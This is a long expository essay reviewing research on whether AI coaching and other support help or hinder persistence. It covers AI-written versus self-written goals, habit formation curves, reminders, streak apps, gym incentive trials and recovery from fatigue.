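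In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let everyone choose how to do two more easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They had also become more convinced that AI was quicker. The study measured this greater reliance while AI was still available, and part of it could come from the convenience of carrying on in the same way. But it suggests that experience with an assistant doesn't automatically correct people's idea of what it saves them. If the woman came to believe that planning a week takes an hour when it takes ten minutes, she might give up when her coach disappeared and never learn that she was wrong.

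Some of the engineering students had found ways to keep making an effort while AI was available. Twelve of the 13 said that they valued learning through effort and were also tempted to let AI do the work, and seven kept their use of it within limits they were happy with. The seven had rules, such as using AI only to check work after a serious attempt, or reminded themselves that the point was to learn how to deal with errors. Tran and colleagues don't think they valued learning more than the others did. One student's rule tests what he can do when AI is taken away, since he thinks you should be able to produce the same code or essay without it after using it. Another student noticed that she did poorly in the modules where she had relied heavily on AI and better in those she had done herself, although she may have relied on it most where she was already struggling.

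## Whether people act on goals an AI helped to write

The woman with the AI coach may have started with only a wish to get fitter. Turning that wish into a goal takes some thought, and a language model can do it in seconds. The wording seems to matter. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory, based on decades of research, holds that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance than vague ones. Coaches often check whether a goal is SMART, meaning specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "I'll get fitter" meets few of these criteria, while "I'll run for 25 minutes on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Sundays until the end of March" meets them all.

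But the theory predicts that good goals work only for people committed to them. An AI could write the woman a better goal but leave her less interested in it.

### When the AI writes the goals

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 470 American adults who had not made a New Year's resolution. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and frustrating. A randomly chosen group then read a paragraph about SMART goals and wrote three of their own. For the other participants, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on each person's reflection. They retyped these goals word for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

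| | People who wrote their own goals | People whose goals the AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| **On the day** | | |
| Formal quality, scored against SMART (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence of achieving the goals (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| **Two weeks later** | | |
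| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 5.67 | 4.35 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The AI's goals scored 2.26 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. Another AI model did the scoring, but four human raters largely agreed with it on the 90 goals they scored. People still felt much less ownership of the AI's goals (by 1.38 standard deviations) and much less commitment to them (by 1.19). They were also less confident of success, although Chi and colleagues had expected the clearer goals to make them at least as confident.

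Two weeks later, 332 people came back, in similar proportions from both groups. People who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. On average, they had also taken at least one concrete step towards 1.95 of their three goals, compared with 1.43 in the AI group.

The AI's goals seemed easier, so effort wasn't why people avoided them. The decision rule can show why someone might still not act on an easier goal. If we treat the ratings as proportions, which is crude, the AI's goals were 22% less important to people, they were 13% less confident of reaching them, and the goals were 12% less difficult. For the woman with the coach, the value of the goal falls from 10 to 7.8, her chance of success from 0.6 to about 0.52, and the effort of a run from 4 to 3.5. Her net value drops from 2 to about 0.6. She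 still runs on an empty evening, but a television programme worth 1 would now keep her at home.

Because people pursued their goals without the AI, the follow-up is a kind of test of what happens after a few minutes of help ends. Help with the financial-aid form was just as brief and had lasting benefits, but a goal, unlike a form, is useful only if the person keeps caring about it.

The gap in action may be smaller than it looks, because people reported their own actions and knew whether an AI had written their goals. People writing their own goals could also choose something they already did, such as swimming every Thursday, and be sure of having acted on it. The AI had only a person's reflection to work from, so it was less likely to pick something that person was about to do anyway. Looser goals are also easier to act on, because more things count as a step towards them.

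### How much does ownership explain?

Chi and colleagues think people acted less on the AI's goals because the goals didn't feel like theirs. They draw on the theory of psychological ownership, which holds that people come to feel something is theirs by putting their own effort and ideas into it, knowing it well and controlling it. Writing a goal involves all three far more than copying one out does. This is close to the idea that effort makes people value a result more.

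They tested the explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups passes through a third factor. On the day, ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the effect on people's ratings, including commitment and importance. (A figure above 100% means that, at equal levels of ownership, the AI's goals would have done slightly better.) These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because people answered similar questions in one sitting. Someone who doesn't agree that "I feel like these are *my* goals" is unlikely to say that the goals reflect what she truly wants.

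Action two weeks later is a better test, and ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on it. The estimated indirect effect through ownership was 0.41, but its confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.81, so the true figure could be close to zero. Most of the difference in action came from something else, perhaps people remembering their goals better or having picked goals that were already under way.

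Chi and colleagues argue that the direction of cause is clear because they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act. This timing does rule out people feeling that a goal was theirs because they had worked on it during the two weeks. But ownership and action could still share a cause, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, not how much people felt they owned them. For example, having wanted to learn the guitar for years would make a person both feel that the goal was hers and pick up a guitar.

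They also report that formal quality explained none of the differences in ownership, commitment, importance or confidence. But nearly all of the AI's goals scored close to 4.7, so knowing a goal's score was almost the same as knowing who wrote it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of quality from the effect of authorship.

Participants filled in a questionnaire on their general self-efficacy before the experiment, and those with lower self-efficacy had a larger loss of ownership over their goals. According to the model, this loss reduced their commitment by 1.57 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.01 for people with high self-efficacy. Chi and colleagues find this troubling because earlier research suggests that people who doubt themselves are the most likely to ask an AI for help. But nobody in this experiment chose whether to have that help, and the result concerns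 how people felt about their goals, not whether they acted on them. An advocate of easier tasks could add that the experiment required everyone to produce three goals. Outside it, people who doubt themselves might write none, and an AI's goal that they half believe in could be better than that.

### When the AI asks and the person decides

An AI coach can help people set goals without writing the goals for them. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested an AI career coach called Leon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They randomly assigned 517 employed people in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. The second group first answered five written questions on topics such as their background, their priorities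 and what energised them. The third group discussed these topics with Leon for about 22 minutes and worked out their goals during the conversation. Leon was instructed not to force goals on anyone.

Two weeks later, the researchers asked people how much progress they had made. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.45 for people who had talked to Leon, 3.34 for people who had answered the written questions and 3.02 for people who had received no support. Leon's advantage over no support was 0.33 standard deviations, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. Its advantage over the written questions was 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. So there is little evidence that the AI helped people make more progress than the written questions did.

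The comparison with the questions may be biased against Leon, though. The app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the questions, and 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session were in that group. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average, and patient people may make more progress. The final analysis included only 323 of the original 517 people.

Leon did make people feel more accountable. They agreed more strongly with statements about accountability, such as that the system would hold them accountable for achieving their goal, by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the written questions and 0.68 compared with no support. This fits a long line of research, known as *Computers Are Social Actors*, in which people apply social rules to machines that talk to them. Leon asked about people's lives, responded to what they said and invited them to check in later. The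 researchers also cite a review of 138 experiments in which monitoring progress helped people reach their goals, and helped more when others could see the results.

According to the mediation analysis, accountability added 0.15 points to the progress of people who had talked to Leon, compared with those who answered the questions. But the people who had talked to Leon were only 0.11 points ahead overall, so the analysis may explain an advantage that doesn't exist. When people described in their own words what had helped them, 13% of those who had talked to Leon mentioned accountability, compared with 14% of those who had no support.

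The feeling also faded. After two weeks, people who had talked to Leon felt no more accountable than people who had answered the questions, though still somewhat more than people with no support. Accountability is a mild kind of pressure, and there was no sign that Leon increased autonomous motivation. If a coach helps by adding accountability, the effect should depend on the coach continuing to check in.

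Participants were asked to set career goals, but 40% of the goals that came out of conversations with Leon had nothing to do with work, compared with 11% to 13% in the other groups. Many of the non-work goals were about fitness, money or leisure. Talking about their priorities seems to have brought out other things people wanted. People who set non-work goals made about as much progress as those who set career goals.

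### Better goals, no more commitment

Leon's conversations produced much more specific goals than either alternative, but people were no more committed to them. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers helps explain why. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) had 543 people in Britain use their phones to set one personal goal and make an if-then plan for it. The woman with the coach might plan, "If it is seven o'clock on a Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes."

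Everyone used what looked like a chatbot, but there were five versions. The simplest worked like a form, explaining what makes a good goal and a good plan and then accepting whatever people typed. The second led people through the process one step at a time with fixed messages. The other three added AI to those steps. One offered three examples suited to the person's goal, one kept asking questions until the goal had a date and a measurable result, and one did both.

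| Version | How specific the goal was (0–4) | Quality of the plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 |
| Fixed steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 |
| Steps and AI examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 |
| Steps and AI feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 |
| Steps, examples and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 |

Fixed steps improved both goals and plans without any AI. Feedback improved them much more, while examples alone didn't help. Commitment was no higher with any of the more advanced versions, and people's intention to carry out their plan was clearly lower with the full chatbot (5.22) than with the plain form (5.87).

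The researchers suggest two possible reasons. People may have felt less free when a chatbot kept asking for more detail, or the detail itself may have put them off. For example, someone who has to name a date for her marathon soon works out how many evenings of training it will take. If she would have quit in week three anyway, she is better off giving up before she spends time and money on training. The researchers can't separate these reasons with this experiment, and they didn't follow up to see what people did.

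People who used the full chatbot felt more as though they were dealing with a human, and people who felt this way were more committed to their goals. This suggests that a chatbot can raise commitment by seeming human while lowering it in some other way, so that the two effects roughly cancel out or leave a small net loss.

### What the AI did in each experiment

The results broadly fit the conditional view, which predicts that they depend on which part of the work the AI took over. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, the AI chose the goals and their wording, and people lost a great deal of motivation. With Leon and the feedback chatbot, people had to supply the substance themselves, and their commitment stayed about the same or fell slightly.

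In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, the people who wrote their own goals had just written 100 words or more reflecting on their year. This put them in much the same position as the people in the Leon trial who answered written questions. Those people did about as well as the ones who talked to Leon. So AI help didn't get people to act more than a short period of reflection did in either experiment. It only did better than no support. The number of people who abandoned the written questions in the Leon trial suggests that many people won't sit down with a list of questions, but they might still have a conversation.

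These experiments differ in so many ways that the pattern is only suggestive. Chi and colleagues asked whether people had taken at least one step, while the Leon trial measured how much progress participants felt they had made and didn't measure ownership. A direct test would give some people a goal written by the AI, ask others questions that lead them to a goal, and have a third group write a draft for the AI to improve, then count the actions each group took toward its goals.

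### Would a human author have done better?

Chi and colleagues compared goals that people wrote themselves with goals that an AI wrote. No group received goals from a human coach, so the loss might come from the AI in particular or from having anyone else write the goals.

Research on ghostwriting points to the second. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) gave 96 people two postcard messages that an AI had written, but told them that one was by an AI and the other by a person called Sasha. People felt slightly more ownership (0.21 standard deviations) of the message they thought was the AI's. Some described AI as a tool, like a word processor, but said Sasha had feelings and deserved credit. Chi and colleagues cite 0.21 as the loss of ownership that AI help causes, but it is how much more ownership people felt when they thought their ghostwriter was an AI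 rather than a person.

In a smaller experiment with 30 people, Draxler and colleagues varied how much people contributed to a postcard, from writing it themselves to receiving a finished text. People who felt more in control felt that the text was more their own. Matching the AI's style to the person's earlier writing made no difference. This casts some doubt on Chi and colleagues' hope that an AI that knows its user better could write goals that feel like her own. But the result may not apply to goals, because a goal has to match what a person wants rather than how she writes, and she has to act on it afterwards.

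People can be less motivated by goals they wrote themselves if an app chooses among them. *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 259 participants in three groups. Two groups used an app to list at least five goals and estimate how valuable each was and how long it would take. For one of these groups, an algorithm, which was not a language model, recommended the goal to work on first. For the other, the app picked a goal from the list at random. The third group named their own most important goal for the week. On a ten-point scale, the typical person's motivation was 8 for a goal they had chosen, 6.3 for the algorithm's choice and 6 for the random one.

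The algorithm's choices were hardly more motivating than random ones, so using an algorithm did little to make up for people not choosing their own goals. The comparison itself favours self-chosen goals, because people who chose rated their favourite of five goals, and a random pick would match the favourite only one time in five. The algorithm also tended to recommend small, quick goals, which people found less useful and less interesting.

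The same thing happens when no AI is involved. A trial among people who had heart disease or a high risk of it turned daily walking into a game with points and levels. According to Physician's Weekly, some patients had to walk 2,000 steps a day more than they had before, while others chose a target between 1,000 and 3,000 extra steps and could change it at any time. Some had to meet the target from the first day, and others worked up to it over eight weeks. The University of Pennsylvania's *Choose personal exercise goals then tackle them immediately* reports that activity rose most among patients who chose their own goals. They had only picked a number from a range, without writing anything, so a fairly small choice may be enough to make a difference.

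*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, a trial of targets set by software, cites a review which found that assigned goals worked better than goals people set themselves, even though people consider their own goals more important. The review's explanation was that people have to keep setting their own goals and often stop doing so. The paper also describes a study in which targets that adapted to the person led to 1,130 more steps over six months than a fixed target of 10,000. Someone who chooses her own goal in January may be glad to let a coach adjust it in March.

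### What two weeks can show

In the study by Chi and colleagues, someone who went for one run in a fortnight would count as having acted on her goal, just as she would if she had run six times. The study's question measures whether people started, which is necessary for persistence but doesn't show that they kept going. People who started well and later gave up would still count as successes.

The gap between the groups also showed signs of closing. Among people who returned after two weeks, commitment had fallen by 0.41 points in the group that wrote their own goals and by 0.05 in the group with an AI's goals. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the second group's commitment being too low to fall much further, but it started at about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left plenty of room. People may instead lose some of their enthusiasm for goals they wrote in a hopeful mood, while people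 with an AI's goals have less enthusiasm to lose. Most of the gap remained, though, and a person who hasn't started after two weeks has missed the period when starting is usually easiest.

Longer studies of goal-setting give mixed results. In the walking trial, the researchers switched the games off after 16 weeks and followed participants for eight more. The group that had chosen its goals and started at once walked just three steps a day less than before, according to Penn Medicine's *Choosing personal exercise goals then tackling them immediately is key*. This is the best evidence here that choosing a goal can matter for months, and it comes from activity trackers rather than self-reports. But *Unraveling Mobile Health Exercise Interventions for Adults*, a review of exercise apps, describes a 48-week study in which people who set their own exercise goals and had a coaching system to help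 them make plans ended up no more active than people who had set no goals.

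## Whether a behaviour survives the end of reminders, rewards and other support

People who think easier tasks sustain persistence can best answer the worry about what happens when help ends by pointing to habit, since the coach only has to keep the woman running until running becomes a habit. Whether that works depends on how long the habit takes to form and what ends up triggering it.

### How a habit forms

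Habits form when people repeat a behaviour in the same situation until the situation sets the behaviour off. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, followed this process in 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students. Each chose something healthy that they didn't already do, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner, and tried to do it at the same point in the day for 84 days. The researchers asked them to log on daily, report whether they had done it, and rate statements such as "I do without thinking". The ratings gave a score from 0 to 42 for how automatic the behaviour felt.

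For many people the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Lally and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's scores:

automaticity = a − b × e^(−c × days)

Here a is the plateau, b is how far the person has to climb to reach it, c is how fast they climb, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The median values were 35 for a, 30 for b and 0.042 for c. Someone with exactly those values would progress like this:

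| Day | Automaticity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 22 |
| 40 | 29 |
| 66 | 33 |
| 84 | 34 |

The first ten repetitions add about ten points, while the ten after day 66 add less than one. A curve like this never quite reaches its plateau, so the researchers counted the days until each person came within 5% of it. The median was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254. The study ended on day 84, so any times longer than that are projections.

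The 66-day figure describes only the 39 volunteers whose data fitted the curve well, out of 96 who took part and 82 who supplied enough data. The people it fitted badly had mostly done the behaviour less often. Lally and colleagues estimate that about half of their volunteers, who all wanted a new habit, didn't repeat the behaviour consistently enough to form one. *The Shape of Habits*, the protocol for a replication, reports that nobody had repeated the study when the team planned its own. According to *How much practice is needed before daily actions are performed*, that team aims to test 800 people.

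Other research gives similar or longer times. In *Time to Form a Habit* (2024), Singh, Murphy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of health habits, four of which reported how long the habit took to form. In one, on healthy eating, the median was 59 days and the range was 4 to 335, but only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. In another, daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become a habit for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

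Exercise may also take longer to become a habit than simpler behaviours. In the study by Lally and colleagues, the median was 91 days for exercise, 65 for eating and 59 for drinking, but each group had only 10 to 15 people, so the difference could be due to chance. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) reports that people typically took months to form a gym habit, while hospital staff took weeks to form a handwashing habit.

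Lally and colleagues studied only things people tried to do every day, but the woman runs three times a week. If each of her runs counts as much as one of their days, she needs 66 runs, or 22 weeks. After four weeks of coaching, her automaticity score would be about 17. The researchers didn't count a plateau below 21 as a habit, because it means the person, on average, doesn't agree that the behaviour is automatic. After three months she would be at about 29. By this rough estimate, a month of help would end too early and three months might be just enough.

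Missing a single day seems to do little harm to a habit that is still forming. Lally and colleagues found 140 occasions when someone missed a day after three successful ones, and the person's score for how automatic the behaviour felt fell by an average of 0.29 points. It recovered once the person resumed. Longer gaps may do more harm. In a 12-week study of exercise by Armitage, people who missed a whole week were less likely to keep going afterwards.

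Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Habit*, reanalysed monthly surveys of 254 people over six months of the COVID-19 pandemic and found one group whose habits grew stronger and another whose habits faded. Habits were stronger when people performed the behaviour often, in a stable setting and for reasons they endorsed, and weaker when people found the behaviour difficult. The link with difficulty fits the argument for making tasks easier, but the cause could run the other way, because a habit makes a behaviour feel easier.

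### When the reminder becomes the cue

An AI coach's reminders can get a woman to run more often, but she may then form a habit of running when her phone buzzes, and the buzzing will stop when she cancels the service.

As a rough example, suppose that without reminders she would run ten times before quitting, and with them twenty. On the median curve, ten runs raise her automaticity by about 10 points and twenty raise it by about 17. If part of the 17 points depends on the buzz, she loses that part when the messages stop. She still ends up with more automaticity than she would have had without reminders, as long as the lost part is less than about 40% of the 17 points. So reminders can build a habit even if they partly replace the cue, provided they add enough runs.

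*Beyond self-tracking and reminders* (Stawarz, Cox and Blandford, 2015) is the most direct comparison of reminders with cues tied to an event, such as finishing breakfast. In its four-week study of different cues and rewards, people who relied on reminders repeated the behaviour more, but it became less automatic. Event-based cues made the behaviour more automatic, and positive reinforcement didn't help. The researchers also reviewed 115 apps that claim to build habits and found that they focused on reminders and self-tracking and didn't support event-based cues.

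After four weeks, though, even a daily behaviour's score has risen only about three-quarters of the way to its plateau on the median curve, so people with reminders might have caught up later. The study also couldn't show whether anyone carried on for months after the reminders ended.

The woman's trigger is seven o'clock on a Tuesday, so she has to notice the time. "When I get home from work" would be a better trigger, because getting home is hard to miss. Lally and colleagues asked their volunteers to use events rather than clock times for this reason.

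A gentler kind of reminder repeats the person's own plan instead of just telling them to act. In a later four-week experiment, people had to report their mood every day and made an if-then plan for doing so. Those who also received reminders of the plan remembered it better and reported their mood more regularly, but the behaviour didn't clearly become more automatic. This is roughly what we would expect if they still relied partly on the reminders, rather than on the cue in their plan, to prompt them.

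Part of the reason may be that people stop trying to remember. *What influences the selection of contextual cues* (Stawarz, Gardner and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people who expected a reminder did worse on memory tests because they put less effort into remembering. Engineers see similar slacking when a robot helps a patient move a leg. Reminders also become less effective as people get used to them and learn to ignore them.

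In one study, 38 people took a vitamin C tablet every day for three weeks, using whatever cues they liked. Most chose cues that saved effort, such as leaving the box where they would see it. Only one person relied mainly on a reminder, which she already used for her contraceptive pill. She took every tablet, but her automaticity score was only 9 on a scale from 4 to 28. People who combined a routine with a particular place missed about one tablet in ten but had an average score of 12. One person's result can't establish a general pattern, and the habit wasn't fully automatic for anybody after three weeks, but her case shows that someone can follow a plan perfectly without forming much of a habit.

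### Streaks, and what happens when people drop the app

Renfree, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Kick the Habit*, interviewed 16 current and former users of Lift, then a popular habit app. Users picked habits, ticked them off each day, and could set reminders. Lift also counted *streaks*, the number of consecutive days on which a user had completed a habit. Interviewees were tracking between 3 and 15 behaviours each, and most said the app had helped them change something. They tended to succeed with small, specific actions added to an existing routine, such as doing something straight after brushing their teeth.

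Half of them used reminders, which often arrived at a bad moment. One man said he wasn't going to do push-ups in a café. More people said streaks kept them going, and one was on about day 340 of a prayer streak.

All 16 users had stopped using Lift at some point, some of them for good, and they tended to drop the behaviours when they stopped. One said it "all kind of collapsed". Another said that without feeling accountable to the app, he would eat the chocolate biscuit and skip the gym. Renfree and colleagues conclude that Lift got people to repeat behaviours by making them depend on the app, which left the new behaviours fragile because people so often abandon apps.

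This looks like dependence in the narrow sense, but the interviews leave a good deal of doubt. People dropped Lift when they changed jobs, moved house or had small children to look after, any of which can stop someone exercising without an app being involved. One person stopped opening it because they were already failing and didn't want to face that. Nobody interviewed similar people who had never used Lift, and they might have given up their push-ups sooner. We can tell from sixteen interviews that this kind of collapse happens, but not how often or how much of it the app causes.

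The argument about streaks applies even to people who have done something hundreds of times. By day 340, a daily prayer should be about as automatic as it will ever get. But Renfree and colleagues argue that if someone prays to keep a streak going, the behaviour stays tied to the streak. When the streak breaks, the person loses part of their reason for praying. Renfree and colleagues draw on a 1999 review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan of experiments on how external rewards affect people's interest in an activity for its own sake.

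A streak counter also exaggerates the effect of a missed day. It resets to zero, whereas Lally and colleagues found that a missed day lowered automaticity scores by about a third of a point out of 42. Someone who believes the counter has good reason to be discouraged and may see little point in starting again the next day.

### A return to baseline or a fall below it

Most of the people in the Lift interviews seem to have gone back to roughly their old habits. That is disappointing, but it isn't evidence that the app harmed them, because many people drift away from exercise anyway. The right comparison is with similar people who never had the app's help.

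Under the decision rule, we should expect behaviour to return to that baseline when help works only by making the behaviour easier or more rewarding at the time. Paying someone to go to the gym makes going more rewarding, but only until the payments stop. GLP-1 weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide make it easier to eat less by reducing appetite. If appetite comes back after someone stops the drug, we should expect at least some of the weight to come back too. The same goes for people who lose weight on meals that somebody else provides, once the meals stop. Regaining weight would then suggest that the help had been working. We could conclude that the drug or the meals had weakened people only if, compared with similar people who never had them, they ended up heavier or found it harder to eat less.

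### When gyms and employers stop paying

Gyms record who comes in, so researchers can see whether people keep coming after the help ends without having to ask them. The largest test is reported in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021). Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week digital programmes to encourage exercise and tried them on 61,293 members of an American fitness chain.

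While the 54 programmes were running, 45% of them (about 24) clearly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. After they ended, only 8% (about four) had a measurable effect. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, two or three of 54 programmes with no effect would be expected to pass it by chance, so the result for any one of the four is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

But when Milkman and colleagues pooled the programmes that had worked, they found some carry-over after the programmes ended. Relative to the original effect, this carry-over was about as large as in earlier studies. The individual programmes were probably too weak for such a small after-effect to be detectable. On average, people who lost a programme that had helped them seem to have done slightly better afterwards than people who never had one.

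The programmes were also a poor test of whether habits outlast support, because they added so few visits. Someone who goes to the gym twice a week makes eight visits in four weeks, and the best programme would have added about two more. On the curve from Lally and colleagues, two extra repetitions add a point or two. The best programme offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout, whereas a broken streak discourages people from coming back.

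Larger payments can have more lasting effects. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid people to go to a gym several times in one month. In both studies, after the payments ended, attendance had risen much more than in the control groups. All of the increase came from people who hadn't been going regularly before. In the second study, weight, waist size and pulse rate also improved, which suggests that people weren't just swapping other exercise for the gym.

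This is evidence against the idea that paying people to do something generally weakens their own motivation to do it. If it did, the people who were paid should have gone less often than the control group once the money stopped. The regulars are a better test of that idea, because they already had reasons of their own that the money could displace, and they didn't account for any of the gain. But people who already have a habit may simply not respond much to outside encouragement. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* reports that gym-goers whose visits were easier to predict responded less to a programme meant to increase attendance.

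The results for beginners aren't consistent, though. Another trial offered some of 690 new gym members $30, $60 or an item worth $30 for making at least nine visits in their first six weeks. A control group got $30 however often they went. The rewards had only a small effect on attendance during the six weeks and no effect on how attendance changed afterwards. Since the rewards hardly increased attendance, there was little extra exercise that could become a habit. New members are also unusually keen, so the rewards may have gone mostly to people who would have come anyway.

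Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, ran their trial at a large American company that paid workers to use its gym. Workers responded strongly, but the long-run effect was "modest, at best". The exception was a group who were also offered a commitment contract, in which they could stake their own money on continuing to exercise. This group was still exercising more a year after the payments ended.

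At least two things could explain that. The contract extended people's support, which gave them more repetitions in which to form a habit. It also required them to decide for themselves to continue, which the payments had not. The second explanation would fit the evidence that people act more on goals they choose. Either way, the workers' support ended in stages, which may be the more useful lesson for someone designing a coach.

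### Is there any sign of people ending up worse off?

Among these studies, *The effect of initial support on fitness center use*, a randomised trial with about 350 new gym members, comes nearest to showing a fall below baseline. The support encouraged people to use the help on offer, and 45% of those who received it booked a free session with a fitness trainer in the first three months, compared with 32% of the control group. But the supported group didn't come to the gym more often. They came on an average of 29 days over six months, compared with 32 for the control group, and 98 days over four years, compared with 109.

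The supported group had 11 fewer days over four years, a small loss that could easily be due to chance. The statistical range runs from about 35 fewer days to 11 more, so the trial is compatible with real harm, no effect or a modest benefit. The timing doesn't suggest that people reacted badly to losing their support, because the supported group was already slightly behind after three months and was never ahead.

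Reminders sometimes have no effect. According to *Digital Nudges Among New Gym Members*, WhatsApp messages didn't increase how often new members went to the gym each week. Members who reported stronger exercise habits did go more often, but going often also gives people more chance to form a habit, so this doesn't show that stronger habits led to more visits.

A drop below the control group is therefore much harder to find in gyms than in the chatbot experiments by Liu and colleagues. Gym studies may be too noisy to detect a small drop. The difference could also arise because none of this help did the exercise for people, whereas the chatbot could solve the whole problem. The conditional view predicts harm only from the chatbot. However, the studies involved different people, tasks and periods, and we may learn little about a year of running from a few minutes of fractions.

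If the help made going to the gym feel harder but people still went, attendance records also wouldn't show it. None of these gym studies reports how hard people found it to keep going after the help ended.

### When people want the support to continue

For some people, the support shouldn't have stopped. Pain and chronic illness don't go away after 12 weeks, and Pea's question about why help should fade applies to physiotherapy classes at least as well as to calculators.

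Nuffield Health, a British charity that runs gyms, offers a free programme for people with joint pain. For 12 weeks, a personal trainer with extra training leads two one-hour sessions a week, each with 40 minutes of exercise and 20 minutes of teaching about pain, goals and planning. For the next 12 weeks, participants can still use the gym for free but have to organise themselves, and after that they have to pay.

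Michael, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *Sustaining physical activity following participation in a joint pain exercise and education*, interviewed 21 people at the end of the led sessions. They followed up with 20 of them at least once, reaching 17 at week 24 and 18 at week 36. They judged that 15 of the 20 were still doing structured exercise at last contact and that five had stopped. Only one person who was exercising at week 24 had stopped by week 36, so the weeks just after the led sessions end seem to matter most.

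Almost everyone missed having an outside commitment, a theme the researchers call "Outsourcing willpower". One woman, who did keep exercising, said that once the sessions were over "the prompt to go has gone". Another kept going by making a commitment to her personal trainer instead of to herself. Several people wanted a follow-on class or a few more weeks with the same trainer.

People also found that the programme had given them support they hadn't noticed. They now had to download an app and book sessions, which had been automatic, and judge for themselves how hard to push a painful knee, because the trainer no longer set the pace. One woman tried the gym alone once, hurt her joints, and decided to stick to classes because someone there would tell her if she was doing it wrong. Another wasn't interested in any class except the one her old trainer taught. They had gained confidence during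 the 12 weeks, but much of it was limited to exercising in that room with that trainer.

The five who stopped mostly talked about being interrupted by illness or worsening pain and not managing to restart. This is a problem for the idea that help need last only until a habit forms. A habit depends on repeating something in a stable setting, and a condition that flares up every few months keeps breaking the pattern. Even people who had kept going said they could easily lose their routine.

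Michael and colleagues attribute the need for outside commitment mainly to a lack of self-management skills. They suggest handing over the planning gradually, so that people choose exercises and book classes while the trainer is still there. They also recommend graduate classes, which many participants wanted, and cheaper gym membership for people who can't afford it. These suggestions address different problems. Practice at booking helps someone who doesn't know how to organise her own exercise, but it does little for someone who knows how and won't go unless somebody is expecting her.

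The study can't show which of these is more common, or what the programme achieved, because it had no comparison group, relied on self-reports, and interviewed only volunteers. Participants also said the interviews had helped them reflect on their progress, so the interviews may have provided further support.

Not all 15 of the people who kept going did so unaided. To replace the help they had lost, some paid for a subsidised membership, one booked sessions with a personal trainer, and others used smartwatches and diaries. If the woman cancels her AI coach and joins a running club that expects her on Tuesdays, a researcher who counted her runs would record her as carrying on without help, although she now relies on the club to get her out of the house.

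## Whether the effort saved works as rest

People who think easier tasks sustain persistence have one argument that doesn't depend on habit. They say an AI coach saves the woman's energy for the run. Saving her energy this way helps only if the chores the coach takes over are tiring enough to affect the run and she rests in the time she gets back.

### How fatigue makes the next effort harder

Psychologists who study work often explain recovery with the *effort-recovery model*. Effort produces reactions such as tiredness and bodily arousal, which fade when the demands stop. According to *Daily Effect of Recovery on Exhaustion*, these reactions fade only if the person stops using the abilities that the work strained. An accountant who spends the evening on her own tax return, for example, isn't recovering. If she starts the next day still tired, she may try harder to keep her work up to standard,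 and according to *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work*, the ill effects of that extra effort build up over time.

Other researchers think fatigue makes further effort seem less worthwhile. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* argues that people sometimes stop partway through a task that hasn't become harder because the same reward no longer seems worth the work. This effect builds up during effort and fades during rest. In one experiment in *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, people made an effort for a set time, rested for as long as they liked, and then made a second effort. After a longer first effort they rested longer, but still not long enough, because they gave up sooner the second time. They had 20 seconds for the rest and the second effort together, so they may have hurried,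 although 20 seconds was enough to recover fully.

In the decision rule, fatigue adds to the effort of a run. Suppose, for illustration, that every ten minutes of chores adds 0.5 to that effort, and that each hour of rest halves what is left. Half an hour of planning on Sunday evening adds 1.5, but almost none of it remains by Tuesday evening. Ten minutes spent picking a session just before the runner goes out adds the full 0.5. If the run would otherwise take 5.7 in effort, it now takes 6.2, more than the 6 it is worth to her, so she stays in. On these numbers, a coach makes her less tired for a run only by taking over the chores that come right before it.

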